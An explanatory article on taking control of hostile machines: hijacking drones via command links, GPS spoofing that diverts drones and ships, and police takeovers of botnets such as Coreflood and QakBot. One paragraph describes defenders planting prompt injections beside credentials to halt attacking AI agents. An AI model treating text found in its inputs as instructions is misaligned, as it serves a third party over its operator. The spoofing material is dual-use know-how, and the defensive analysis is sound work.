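# Taking control of a hostile autonomous system as a form of defence

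## What it means to take over a hostile machine in self-defence

Taking over a hostile machine means making it obey the defender instead of its operator. It is an alternative to blocking or destroying the machine, and it applies to drones, networks of infected computers and AI programs that break into systems. If a small drone flies over an airport, for example, police or soldiers can shoot it down, but it then falls, with whatever it carries, wherever its momentum takes it. They can also jam it, which means drowning out its radio signal so that the receiver gets nothing usable. A jammed drone does whatever it is programmed to do when it loses its signal. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a July 2026 study for the US Congress, it flies home, moves to another preset location or hovers. The third option is to take the drone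 over and land it intact at a place the defenders choose.

At the Boston Marathon in April 2024, federal officers detected a drone within a few blocks of the finish line during the race, intercepted it in flight and landed it in a secure location, where bomb technicians examined it. Officers then went to the apartment of a Boston man who admitted to flying it, according to *Boston Man Charged with Violating National Defense Airspace* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts). He agreed to pay a $5,000 fine and give up the drone. Prosecutors did not disclose how the officers had seized the drone.

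Diversion is a weaker result than takeover. The defender misleads a machine so that it misses its goal, but does not fully control where it goes or what it does next. Published figures rarely separate diversions from takeovers, or either from cases where an officer simply picked a drone up off the ground. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026) says federal agencies seized more than 700 drones at that summer's football World Cup, but not how many they took over in the air. Some agencies certainly had the equipment to take over drones. Flying (2026) reported that host states had spent federal money on "radio signal takeover devices", and DroneDJ's *How police quietly took control of rogue World Cup drones* (2026), an article friendly to the product, says more than 20 public safety agencies used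 one manufacturer's system.

### How much the machine does on its own

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Many hostile machines are only partly autonomous, and their degree of autonomy determines what a defender can target.

A remotely piloted drone depends on its command link, the radio or cable connection through which an operator controls it. A pre-programmed drone can do without that link once it is in the air, but it needs an accurate fix of its own position to follow its list of waypoints. A machine that decides for itself chooses its next move from what it senses or reads, as when a drone picks out a target in a camera image or a program exploring a computer network selects what to try next. Autonomy therefore removes the command link as a weak point but leaves the machine more dependent on inputs that a defender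 may be able to falsify.

Real machines mix these arrangements. An ordinary commercial drone is remotely piloted until it loses its signal, then follows pre-programmed instructions. The Congressional Budget Office notes that Russia and Ukraine now fly some drones along stored waypoints and steer others through thin fibre-optic cables that trail behind the aircraft. A pilot still flies the cable-guided drones, but they have no radio link that defenders could jam or imitate.

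### Four ways in

Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (2026), the Pentagon body that coordinates American work against drones, published a handbook on countering them in July. As Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026) summarises it, a defender can defeat a drone through its communications link, its navigation, its software or physical force. The first three are ways to influence a machine, and AI programs can also be influenced through the text they read.

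The command link is the most direct route to control because it carries the drone's orders. A defender can jam it or spoof it. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. If that signal is a valid command and the drone has no reliable check on who sent it, the drone carries out the command and the defender has taken it over. Jamming requires much less knowledge of the target but gives much less control. Usage of these terms varies. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) uses "spoofing" for modifying signals and "hacking" for gaining access to a drone's communications. The Congressional Budget Office points to a lag between engaging a drone with radio defences and defeating it, which in some cases is long enough for a spying drone to finish its job. A system that singles out one drone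 must also stay on it until it is out of action, and cannot engage drones on other frequencies in the meantime.

A machine also acts on what it measures of its surroundings, and many drones rely most on satellite navigation. A receiver works out its position from the timing of signals from several satellites. Those signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so stronger false signals can make the receiver compute the wrong position. The autopilot then corrects for an error that does not exist and steers the drone off course. This can work even on a pre-programmed drone with no command link. Often, though, the defender can only divert the drone from its target and cannot choose where it comes down. Other receivers within range may also pick up the false signals.

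A defender can also take over the computers that run or direct the machine, such as a drone's ground station. A botnet is a network of infected computers that obey one operator without their owners' knowledge. These computers commonly collect their orders from a server. Whoever controls that server can command the network, which makes the server an attractive target for police. Hale, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposes a defending drone that carries the means to attack a hostile drone's software. Access to the computers can give a defender more control than the other routes, but it also raises the hardest questions of ownership, since the infected machines in a botnet belong to people who have usually done nothing wrong.

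The text route exists because AI agents cannot dependably tell their operator's instructions from the other text they read. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by using tools over many steps with little human input. It reads a file, runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The model receives its operator's instructions and the material it finds along the way as one stream of text. A prompt injection is text placed in that material that the agent treats as an instruction. Attackers use prompt injections against other people's agents, and defenders have begun to use them against attackers' agents. In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) relays a finding by the company Tracebit that injections placed beside passwords and keys in cloud storage were often enough to halt an attacking agent. The method relies on the safety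 limits that developers build into their models, and Schneier expects more attackers to run models without such limits.

### How far a response reaches

Defenders can respond in many ways, which are most usefully ordered by how far each one intrudes on the other party's property.

| Response | Against a drone | Against a botnet or an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Track it by radar, camera or radio | Record its traffic; plant a decoy, such as a fake password, that reveals whoever touches it |
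| Block | Jam its link; cover the site with mesh | Refuse its connections; encrypt the data it is after |
| Mislead | Feed it a false position | Feed it false data |
| Stop | Force it down or destroy it | Shut down the malicious program; make the agent abandon its task |
| Steer | Fly it to a chosen landing place | Give the infected computers or the agent new orders |
| Enter the operator's own computers | Break into the ground station | Break into the attacker's machines |

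The last of these is counter-intrusion, better known as hacking back. Takeover in the strict sense begins with steering. One operation can cover several rows. For example, police who enter a botnet's server and use it to send every infected computer a shutdown order have entered, steered and stopped the botnet.

How far a defender reaches into a machine doesn't determine how much damage the machine suffers. Landing a hostile drone by sending it commands takes deeper control of someone else's machine than shooting it down, but leaves the drone intact. AI agents are harder to place in this order, because a defender can stop an agent running on a computer in another country by planting text on the defender's own server, without acting outside that server. The table classifies actions by their effect on the other party's machine, so this counts as stopping.

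Specialists in network security use a similar scale. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back*, an essay on American law, describes eight tactics, from recording traffic on the defender's own network to attacking the intruder's computers with malicious software. About eight years before the present wave of AI agents, the GW Center for Cyber and Homeland Security's *Into the Gray Zone* examined the middle of that range under the name "active defence". The term comes from US Army discussions of the 1970s, where it covered limited counterattacks inside the contested area, aimed "against the capability, not the adversary". That phrase fairly describes steering a hostile machine while leaving its operator alone, but it doesn't cover breaking into the operator's own computers. Lawfare's *GW Center for Cyber and Homeland Security Releases New Report* quotes the centre as insisting that active defence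 and hacking back are not synonyms.

### Why defenders want control

The plainest reason to take over a hostile drone instead of shooting it down is falling debris. The Congressional Budget Office warns that bullets that miss come back down, that wreckage or a drone's payload can land on civilians after a mid-air collision, and that a laser that misses can blind a person or damage a satellite. A controlled landing avoids most of these risks. Manufacturers have made this point for at least a decade. In 2016 the Italian company Finmeccanica told customers that its system could take control of a drone and land it away from people without disturbing phones or emergency channels. Dillow (2016) reported the claim in *This Counter-Drone System Will Safely Hijack and Capture Rogue Drones*, alongside a promotional video from the company that was not a test of the system.

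Another attraction of takeover is its precision. Hale criticises broad jamming because it affects friendly systems, and an incident in Washington suggests how serious radio side effects can be. On 1 March 2025 airliners near Reagan National Airport received false collision warnings. Senator Ted Cruz blamed the US Navy and the Secret Service for testing counter-drone equipment on the frequency band that the warning system uses, and FlightGlobal reported that the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, confirmed this. The Secret Service denied testing any drone system in the area that day, according to Flying. In July 2026 the FAA was still working towards a limit on radio interference from counter-drone equipment at airports.

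An intact machine is also evidence. In Boston, investigators learned more from the intact drone than they would have from a burnt airframe. Technicians could check it for explosives, and officers found its pilot the same day.

The cost argument for takeover is weaker than it looks. Hale observes that many commercial drones are cheap beside the military systems meant to defeat them, which favours any method that does not use a missile on each one. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that radio detection and defeat equipment for 100 bases would cost $1.3 billion, against $7.4 billion for a full defence with radars and interceptors. But the cheaper option protects about 100 square miles around each base, while the full defence protects 557. The office's radio equipment also interferes with the link generally and need not seize the drone, so the figures suggest that radio defence is cheap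 but do not show what takeover would cost.

The equipment is also not always ready for use. Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results* reported that 62 per cent of the detection technologies in FAA tests at five airports completed the programme, but only 33 per cent of those meant to counter a drone did. Even a perfect takeover can come too late. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, Joint Interagency Task Force 401 points out that a drone sent to disrupt an event succeeds merely by forcing officials to close the airspace.

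### Wrong targets, responsibility and provocation

In February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near El Paso, Texas, that belonged to US Customs and Border Protection. The government's joint statement called the drone "seemingly threatening" (Associated Press, *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, the border agency had fired such a laser nearby without coordinating with the FAA, which then closed El Paso's airport for several hours, according to Funk's *Congress let more law enforcement agencies to down rogue drones* (2026). A source told ABC News (2026) that the target of that earlier shot was a balloon, and the Associated Press later reported that the shot hit nothing.

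Takeover would not have prevented the mistake about the drone, but it would have limited the damage, since the military could have handed the aircraft back. That matters because most suspicious drones may have careless rather than hostile owners. According to FedScoop's *Drones in Dallas* (2026), officers in Dallas seized more than 90 drones during the World Cup, and the pilots often did not know about the flight restrictions. The FBI agent in charge said it took a great many officers to judge how much of a threat each drone posed.

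The wrong target is harder to recognise on computer networks. Attribution means establishing which person, company or state is responsible for an action, and Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* shows that one attack can be attributed in several ways. In Lin's invented case, someone attacks a US Defense Department computer from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, aged 84. A man in Greece controls Karen's machine. He works for a Russian crime group whose leader is friends with a Russian intelligence officer, and the officer has complained about that Defense Department site. An investigator can attribute the attack to a machine, to the man at the keyboard or to whoever is ultimately responsible. Finding Karen's computer may be enough to halt the traffic, but it is no basis for retaliation.

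A defender who takes command also takes on some responsibility for what happens next. Officers who take over a drone choose where it lands, and therefore where a payload that explodes on landing goes off. An order that removes malicious software from thousands of infected computers may crash a few of them. CircleID (2017) warns that an attacker who can provoke a victim into striking a third party leaves the victim worse off than if it had done nothing. In 1999 the web company Conxion, which hosted the World Trade Organization's servers, traced a flood of hostile traffic and sent it back to its source. The GW Center for Cyber and Homeland Security considers this perhaps the first widely known private use of active defence. If the source had been a hijacked computer like Karen's, Conxion would have been attacking a bystander.

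The remaining worry is escalation, an increase in a conflict's intensity, scope or number of parties. Aspen Digital describes a cycle in which a victim strikes back, the attacker retaliates, and each side considers its own actions defensive. The more intrusive a response is, the more easily the other side can see it as an attack. If a defender jams a drone and it flies home, the operator loses only time. If the defender lands the drone and keeps it, the operator loses the aircraft and any data on board, and an operator that is a government may feel obliged to respond.

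## How drones are taken over or led astray

A defender can take full control of a drone by imitating its pilot on the command link, but only after studying that type of link. False satellite navigation signals affect a much wider range of drones, but usually only make them miss their targets.

### Imitating the pilot

A commercial drone and its handset constantly exchange short digital messages, in a format that drones of the same model generally share. Engineers who study a model in advance can work out which messages make it climb, turn or land, and add that model to a library. When a drone of the same type appears over a stadium, the defending system recognises its radio traffic, sends messages in the same format and overrides the pilot. When this works, the defender gains complete control, according to DroneShield's *What is the Best Drone Defeat Technique?* DroneShield promotes jamming,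 a rival method, so it had little reason to exaggerate the effectiveness of takeover.

The method works only on a weakly protected link. On a well-protected one, the handset proves its identity with a secret it shares with the drone, and the drone ignores any message without that proof. Encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, makes it much harder to learn the message format. DroneShield treats drones with encrypted links as immune, although the check on the sender matters more than the secrecy of the message.

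The benefit of a takeover depends on which command the defender sends. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *RF-Cyber for Counter-UAS*, Jeffrey Starr, the marketing chief of D-Fend Solutions, which sells takeover systems, says his company's product detects the drone, locates both the aircraft and its pilot, and identifies the type. The officer in charge can then make the drone fly home or hover, or take full control and land it somewhere safe. Sending the drone home returns it to a pilot who may try again, though that could still be the better choice if it might be carrying a bomb. Landing it lets officers keep the aircraft as evidence, and they may already know where the pilot is.

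Takeover is also slower than jamming. A jammer can act on ten drones at once, whereas DroneShield says takeover systems often handle drones one at a time and need seconds or sometimes minutes for each. If a system needs 30 seconds per drone and ten arrive together, it starts on the tenth after four and a half minutes. By then, a drone flying at 15 metres per second has covered about four kilometres.

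Starr counters that jamming may work only temporarily and can disrupt other communications nearby. Both companies are describing a competitor's product, so neither is neutral. But DroneShield's main objections follow from how takeover works, so a reader can check them without trusting the company. For example, a system that relies on a library of drone models cannot command a model that is missing from it.

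### What official tests have shown

Public claims that a named takeover product succeeded in an official test come from the company that sells it. Governments have tested such equipment but have released little information about how often takeover works.

In September 2021, INTERPOL and the Norwegian police ran a three-day exercise at Oslo's Gardermoen airport during normal flight operations, because INTERPOL saw too little information on how to assess counter-drone systems in real conditions (INTERPOL, 2022). That November, D-Fend Solutions (2021) announced that its product had located several drones there, taken control of one and landed it safely. If the announcement is accurate, takeover worked once at a busy airport, on a drone that the organisers had supplied or approved. One landing is too few to estimate a success rate, and INTERPOL cautions that the 2021 performance may not predict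 later results.

The American record has a similar gap. The low completion rate in the FAA's airport trials covered every kind of equipment for stopping drones, not takeover systems alone. Defense Daily reported that the agency was still analysing the equipment's performance when the official in charge gave that figure. *Protecting Airports from Rogue Drones* (McNabb, 2023) reports that D-Fend had already described its system as successfully tested at a second airport in the programme. A system can complete a test programme and still miss many drones. Federal staff were still checking the effectiveness of counter-drone systems at a Florida test range in July 2026, according to the FAA's *Risk Appetite and RF Threshold Associated with C-UAS in an Airport Environment* (2026).

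Operational figures from the World Cup don't show how many drones were taken over. *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (Putman, 2026) reports that the FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter restricted zones at the tournament. Part-way through, officials said that they had intercepted some of the drones in the air, according to *More than 300 drones have been seized since start of World Cup* (ABC7 New York, 2026). Those drones could have been taken over, or they could have been jammed and come down by themselves.

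One recent assessment suggests that takeover may be getting harder. The security company OnDefend examined two current drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI between October 2025 and March 2026 and found no viable way to hijack them, according to sUAS News' *Independent assessment clears DJI drones of critical national security risks* (2026). DJI authorised the work, which gives some reason for caution, but the testers took the drones from shops and dealers' existing stock and did not warn DJI which units they were buying (Drone News Africa, 2026). OnDefend was investigating American worries about hidden access and data leaving the country. It did not test the drones against police equipment, so its finding does not prove that a takeover system would fail on those two models. But if manufacturers are fixing the weaknesses that takeover relies on, a success against an older drone in 2021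 is weak evidence that takeover would work on the drones now on sale.

### Drones with no link to imitate

Some drones use radio links that no library contains. DroneShield says a drone with an unknown format is immune, while D-Fend says its product can deal with home-built drones as well as commercial ones. Both statements can be true, since many home-built drones use off-the-shelf parts, possibly including a radio that D-Fend has already studied. A format that the builder wrote from scratch won't be in the library. Manufacturers can also make a familiar model immune by accident. An update that changes the message format can do this until engineers study the model again, and one that adds encryption may do it permanently.

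A pre-programmed drone needs no commands in flight, so its builder can leave out the command receiver. Fibre-optic drones keep the pilot but replace the radio with a cable, which also carries the camera picture back. The pilot can steer by that picture alone, so a false satellite position may have little effect.

These drones have spread quickly in the war in Ukraine. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that they made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20 per cent. In November a Ukrainian presidential adviser, Serhii Beskrestnov, said Russian forces had also stepped up their use of a cable-guided model called Molniya on several parts of the front, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). By then a Chinese company was offering Russian buyers reels of cable up to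 100 kilometres long, according to Safronov (2026) in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*. The offer shows that sellers expect demand for long flights, though it does not prove that a drone has flown 100 kilometres on such a cable.

The cable can be cut, which stops the drone without giving anyone control of it. According to Chapple, in *«Розумний колючий дріт»* ("Smart barbed wire"), Ukraine has deployed a fence-like device that catches and severs trailing fibres.

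The easiest drones to take over are unmodified commercial models, the kind careless hobbyists fly. An attacker who expects a takeover system can buy a different model, encrypt the link, program the route in advance or control the drone through a cable. Command-link takeover is therefore more useful to police at a football match, where the law allows it, than to soldiers whose enemy adapts every few months.

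### Why a false position sends a drone the wrong way

An autopilot steers to close the gap between the drone's computed position and the planned one, so a false shift in one direction sends the drone in the other. If a drone is directly above its target when false signals move its computed position 3 kilometres east, the autopilot flies west until the computed position matches the target again. The drone is then actually 3 kilometres west of the target.

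To put the same example in symbols, let *T* be the target, *x* the drone's true position and *e* the false shift, all measured in kilometres eastward. The computed position is *x* + *e*. The autopilot steers until *x* + *e* = *T*, so the drone ends up at *x* = *T* − *e*, where the defender can choose *e* but not *T*.

The drone misses by *e*, whatever its target, so a defender can spoil an attack without knowing where the drone is going. This is the method's main advantage. But the place where the drone comes down, *T* − *e*, depends on the target, which the defender may not know. If a hospital stands 3 kilometres west of the target, a shift that sends the drone 3 kilometres west saves the target but puts the drone over the hospital. To bring the drone to a chosen field at *F*, the defender needs a shift of exactly *T* − *F*, so if the defender's guess at the target is wrong by 5 kilometres,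 the drone will miss the field by 5 kilometres.

A defender who can track the drone accurately can also keep adjusting the shift to push the aircraft along step by step. This is much closer to a takeover but much harder, because the defender has to know where the drone really is at every moment, predict how its autopilot will respond and estimate its intended path. A delay or a wrong guess can make the drone crash.

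The false signals must also keep working long enough, because a drone that leaves the affected area with fuel to spare may pick up genuine signals and correct its course. Many aircraft also carry inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation so that a computer can estimate position without outside signals. That estimate gets worse with distance. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones* gives a drift of around 2,000 metres for every 100 kilometres travelled by weapons that have lost their satellite fix. If the error grows evenly, a weapon that loses its signal 50 kilometres from the target misses by about a kilometre, so it could miss a power station but still hit the city around it.

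### Iran and the captured American drone

In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone that the CIA had been flying. An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor (*Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*) that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's links to its operators, which forced it onto autopilot. The engineer said they then falsified its satellite position so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan.

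The story fits the arithmetic unusually well because a drone flying home has a fixed destination, and a defender who has watched earlier flights may know where it is. A defender who knows *T* can work out the shift that would bring the aircraft down at a chosen place. The engineer also explained that Iran had covered the drone's underside for the cameras because its belly was damaged. The landing site and the home base differed in height by a few metres, he said, so the drone landed hard.

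The mechanism is plausible, but that does not show Iran used it. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, called the Iranian claims highly questionable, because the drone should have been navigating by encrypted military signals that are extremely hard to imitate. They also mention some experts' suggestion that jamming those signals might have made the drone fall back on civilian ones, if its designers had allowed that. The engineer told the Monitor that the protected signals had not been a major obstacle, but he offered no proof.

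American officials blamed a malfunction. Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, doubted Iran's claim to have hijacked the RQ-170 and quoted an official who called the claim "ludicrous". The US Air Force said it knew why the aircraft had crashed but would not give details, according to SecurityWeek. A WIRED article excerpted in UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *WIRED* (2011) described the feat as possible but far harder than Iran made it sound. Neither government published flight data that could settle the matter. Iran's claim is best treated as unproved, although people often cite the incident as the first great drone hijacking.

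### The Texas experiments

In June 2012, Shepard and colleagues at the University of Texas tested the idea on their own drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The drone was a small helicopter of a kind police forces used, about five feet long and weighing about ten pounds. While it hovered about 60 feet above the ground, the team sent false signals from a hilltop about 620 metres away, making its computed position drift. The drone moved in the opposite direction, as expected.

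In the most dramatic runs, the false signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so the autopilot made it descend towards the ground until a safety pilot took over. The drone measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the satellite reading of height, but its software still used the satellite reading of vertical speed, which introduced the error. A second sensor gives little protection if the software still mixes false data into the same estimate.

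The researchers concluded that they had shown short-term control in three dimensions. They also wrote that causing a crash is not difficult but "fine-grained control certainly is". They had favourable conditions, since they owned the drone, knew how it worked and had it hover at a known spot. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) described the result as the takeover of an unprotected drone in ideal conditions. Shepard and colleagues add that the drone was the same as those sold to customers, so the lack of protection was normal for the time.

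Later research from the same laboratory defines "capture" more narrowly than most readers would expect. Kerns, Shepard, Bhatti and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, count a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate the drone's own *estimates* of its position and speed. They treat the aircraft's actual movement separately, as control after capture, so a defender can capture a drone and still achieve only a diversion. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* addressed the harder problem of steering a drone fully without crashing it, testing popular DJI and Autel models in a closed chamber to learn what that would take.

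In June 2013 the Texas team misled the crew of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, at the invitation of those on board. Bhatti and Humphreys describe the test in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*. The team made the yacht's reported position slide slowly to one side, as though an ocean current were pushing it. The captain steered to cancel the drift and kept the reported position within about 200 metres of the planned line. These corrections, which an autopilot would also have made, took the real ship steadily away from that line.

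The transmitter was on the yacht, and its operators had a genuine satellite fix throughout, so they always knew where the yacht was. A defender may not know the true position of a distant drone.

Bhatti and Humphreys also tested whether software could have caught the deception by comparing the satellite position with the ship's compass and speed. A detector they designed missed the slow opening phase in the recorded data. When they made the false drift much faster, the detector caught it in time for four of the five timings they tried.

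In their calculations, which assume a detector set to raise a false alarm about once a month, an attack's chance of success depends heavily on how far off course the ship must go. If the ship has 400 metres or less to spare before it is in danger, the worst-case attack has a more than 90 per cent chance of succeeding before the alarm sounds. If it has 7 kilometres to spare, the chance is close to zero. A small diversion can be mistaken for the effect of wind or current, while a large one takes time and gives the software more chances to detect it. These figures are for ships, which respond slowly, so they do not apply directly to drones.

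An accident in 1995 had already shown how readily a crew can trust a wrong position. The antenna cable of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* came loose shortly after it left Bermuda, and its navigation unit began to estimate the position from compass and speed alone. The crew did not notice, and the officers explained away a missing buoy. The ship had drifted 31 kilometres off course by the time it ran aground off Nantucket.

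### Ukraine's diversion figures

Ukraine has used the method on a far larger scale than any experiment. Its main target is the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers along pre-programmed routes. On 26 November 2024 Russia launched 188 of them, a record at the time. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Sends Shahed Drones Back to Russia and Belarus Using Spoofing Technology*, which draws on the Ukrainian air force and the French newspaper Le Monde, reports that Ukrainian forces shot down 76 and diverted 95, about half, with false satellite signals. These two figures leave out 17 drones. Litnarovych adds that 43 Shaheds ended up in Belarus over the three days to 26 November.

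Lima is a network of ground stations that both jams and spoofs. The company Cascade Systems built it, and a Ukrainian unit called Night Watch operates it. It has reportedly worked against weapons including the Kinzhal, a hypersonic air-launched ballistic missile.

| Period | Reported result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 to early 2026 | 58 of 59 Kinzhals failed to reach the sites Lima protected | Night Watch; the army's head of electronic warfare agrees |
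| January to March 2026 | 26 Kinzhals, 33 cruise missiles and more than 10,000 drones diverted or brought down | Cascade Systems |
| An 18-month period | More than 20,500 Shaheds jammed | Cascade Systems |

The Kinzhal results come from the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* (2026), the quarterly results from Hubina's *Ukrainian electronic warfare system Lima has downed 26 Kinzhal missiles* (2026), and the 18-month total from Kyiv Post, which relayed a Politico report. The accounts variously describe weapons as "downed", "diverted", "suppressed" and "jammed", which may not mean the same thing. For example, a jammed Shahed may still hit something near its target.

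The people vouching for Lima all have a stake in it. Cascade sells the system and Night Watch runs it. Maksym Skoretsky, the army official who confirmed the Kinzhal figure, heads the branch that uses such equipment. Cascade gave the Kyiv Independent a video of a Kinzhal falling in a rural area, and Night Watch's commander supplied one of a crash site in an empty field. The videos support individual cases, but they cannot establish a rate of 58 in 59.

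The newspaper also reported air force figures that do not fit easily with the maker's. By late February 2026 the air force had counted 86 Kinzhals fired at Ukraine in four years, an average of about five a quarter. Cascade claims 26 in the first quarter of 2026 alone, yet the air force was recording a sharp decrease in Kinzhal attacks around that time. One possible explanation is that the air force leaves some lost missiles out of its reports. Night Watch's commander said that one missile had appeared as "locationally lost" until his unit found the wreck.

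Even an honest observer would find diversions hard to count, because being sure that defenders diverted a drone requires knowing where it was going and ruling out a fault. Decoys add to the difficulty. According to *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (Axe, 2025), Russia sent 270 armed Shaheds and 196 decoys in an attack on the night of 12 December 2025. Ukraine's air force reported that it had shot down or suppressed 417 Shaheds, a total that includes both destroyed and diverted drones. The Belarus figure is in principle easier to check, because drones that cross a border can leave radar tracks and wreckage outside Ukraine's control.

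It is reasonable to believe that Ukraine diverts a great many drones, and to treat the near-perfect success rates as unconfirmed claims. The physics is sound, and the Texas team demonstrated the method openly. Russia has also kept fitting its weapons with better antennas to reject false signals, which suggests that the signals have some effect.

Low cost is a large part of the appeal. Kyiv Post reports that each Lima station costs up to $68,000 and that a major city may need 30 to 100 of them. Cascade compares the total for a city with the price of a single Patriot interceptor missile, which can be used only once. The estimate does not include any damage the diverted weapons cause where they land.

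The maker and the army differ somewhat on that damage. Cascade told Hubina that the air defence network steers weapons towards the safest possible zones. Night Watch's commander also speaks of sending missiles into open fields, but he told Politico that some past attacks had failed because the weapons' computed position was in Peru. Such a large position error may well ruin an attack, but it cannot steer a missile to a particular field. Diverted weapons may often land in fields simply because most land around a city is not built up.

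Skoretsky says more bluntly that jammed drones and missiles still fall and hit something, and that an intact weapon does more damage on the ground than debris from one destroyed in the air. Landing a drone at a chosen spot is safer than shooting it down, which is one of the main arguments for takeover, but diverting an armed drone to an unknown spot may be more dangerous. The weapon may also come down in another country, as the Belarus flights and, later, Ukrainian drones straying into Baltic airspace have shown.

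In the December 2025 attack, which mainly targeted Odesa, on the Black Sea, some Shaheds appear to have landed softly on land or water. Axe concludes from videos shot around the city that Ukrainian signals gave the drones a false height, which made them descend. This would be the same method used at White Sands, applied to a 440-pound weapon. The explanation is plausible, but footage of a soft landing cannot by itself rule out a fault or an empty tank.

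If the explanation is right, the defenders controlled only the drone's descent, although Axe's headline refers to taking control. The evidence doesn't show that they chose where it landed. The defence also didn't stop the attack as a whole, which cut off power to a million people. An armed Shahed that lands softly may still have a live warhead, which someone has to approach and make safe.

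## How police have taken over networks of infected computers

Police have been taking over botnets since at least 2011, so these operations have the longest public record of any defensive takeovers. The record is also more detailed than the one for drones, because American investigators need a court's permission and must explain under oath what they intend to send to other people's computers. But nearly all of it comes from the agencies that ran the operations.

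### How a botnet gets its orders

The malicious software (malware) on an infected computer usually downloads instructions at regular intervals. It looks up a domain name and connects to the control server behind it, which may instruct it to send spam, send back stolen passwords or install a newer version of the malware. One server can control hundreds of thousands of computers this way. Police can take control of the network by taking over the server or by redirecting the domain name to a server of their own.

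Police gain less by switching off the criminals' server than by replacing it. The Coreflood malware recorded what people typed so that criminals could steal from their bank accounts. According to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*, Coreflood kept running and collecting financial information when its server did not respond. The department therefore replaced the criminals' server with its own and used it to respond to the infected computers.

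The malware also has to accept the commands police send. Coreflood was quite old and, unlike many newer botnets, did not check who had sent a command, according to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011). A drone with a poorly protected command link has the same weakness. To take over a botnet that does check, police need the server and either the operator's secret key or a command that the malware will carry out without it.

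Infected machines make the first contact, so police don't need a list of victims. The command police send in reply reaches only computers that are running the malware.

### Four operations

| Operation | Machines | Command | Authority | How owners were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | Over 2 million infected worldwide | Stop running | Restraining order from a federal court in Connecticut | Through internet providers; the FBI contacted some organisations directly |
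| Emotet, 2021 | About 1.6 million, over 45,000 of them in the US | Install a police file that cuts contact with the operator | Foreign authorities for servers abroad; US warrants for American machines | Through hosting companies and foreign authorities; a Dutch police website |
| QakBot, 2023 | Over 700,000, more than 200,000 of them in the US | Download an uninstaller | Warrant from a federal court in California | Public lookup sites; national response teams |
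| PlugX, 2024–25 | About 4,258 US computers and networks cleaned | Delete itself | Nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania | Through internet providers |

These counts of infected computers come from the US government and measure different things. The Coreflood count covers nearly a decade of infections and the Emotet count covers April 2020 to January 2021, so neither shows how many machines were infected on the day police acted. The PlugX count includes only American machines that the FBI cleaned.

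The Coreflood order let the government send the stop command only to computers in the United States. The command lasted until the computer was restarted, when the malware requested instructions again and received the same command. The Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that daily requests from infected American machines fell by nearly 90 per cent in nine days. Requests from abroad fell by more than 75 per cent even though machines there never received the stop command, so the command probably does not explain most of the decline. Prosecutors gave two other reasons: antivirus companies caught up once Coreflood could no longer update itself, and owners who heard about the infection may have disconnected or cleaned their machines.

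The stop command was still useful because it gave owners time. One hospital network found that about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers were infected, and it could concentrate on repairs because the malware was no longer sending data out.

The FBI obtained written consent from victims before removing the malware from their computers. By June it had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 victims, none of whom reported any harm, according to Krebs on Security (2011). Owners could also opt out of the command that stopped the malware from running. Where the malware had not been removed, it would start running again once the FBI shut down its server, but the criminals no longer had the domain names they had used to reach the infected computers.

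The operators of the Emotet botnet infected computers and let other criminals install malware on them, including ransomware, which typically locks files until their owner pays. Police in several countries took over Emotet's servers in January 2021. Officers outside the United States replaced the malware on those servers with a file of their own, and infected computers downloaded it during a routine update, according to the US Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. The file left any other malware in place.

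Waiting for infected computers to request the file takes time. The Justice Department (2021) told a court in February that about 2,000 American computers had received the file in just over three weeks, while thousands with a known recent infection had not. Owners may have cleaned or scrapped some of those computers, so nobody knows what share of active infections the file had reached. On 25 April German police sent out a module that uninstalled Emotet, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021), a notice from Hong Kong's computer emergency team.

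With QakBot, which also delivered ransomware, the FBI went straight to removing the malware. It routed the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which instructed infected computers "in the United States and elsewhere" to download an uninstaller, according to the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Like the Emotet file, the uninstaller did not remove other malware.

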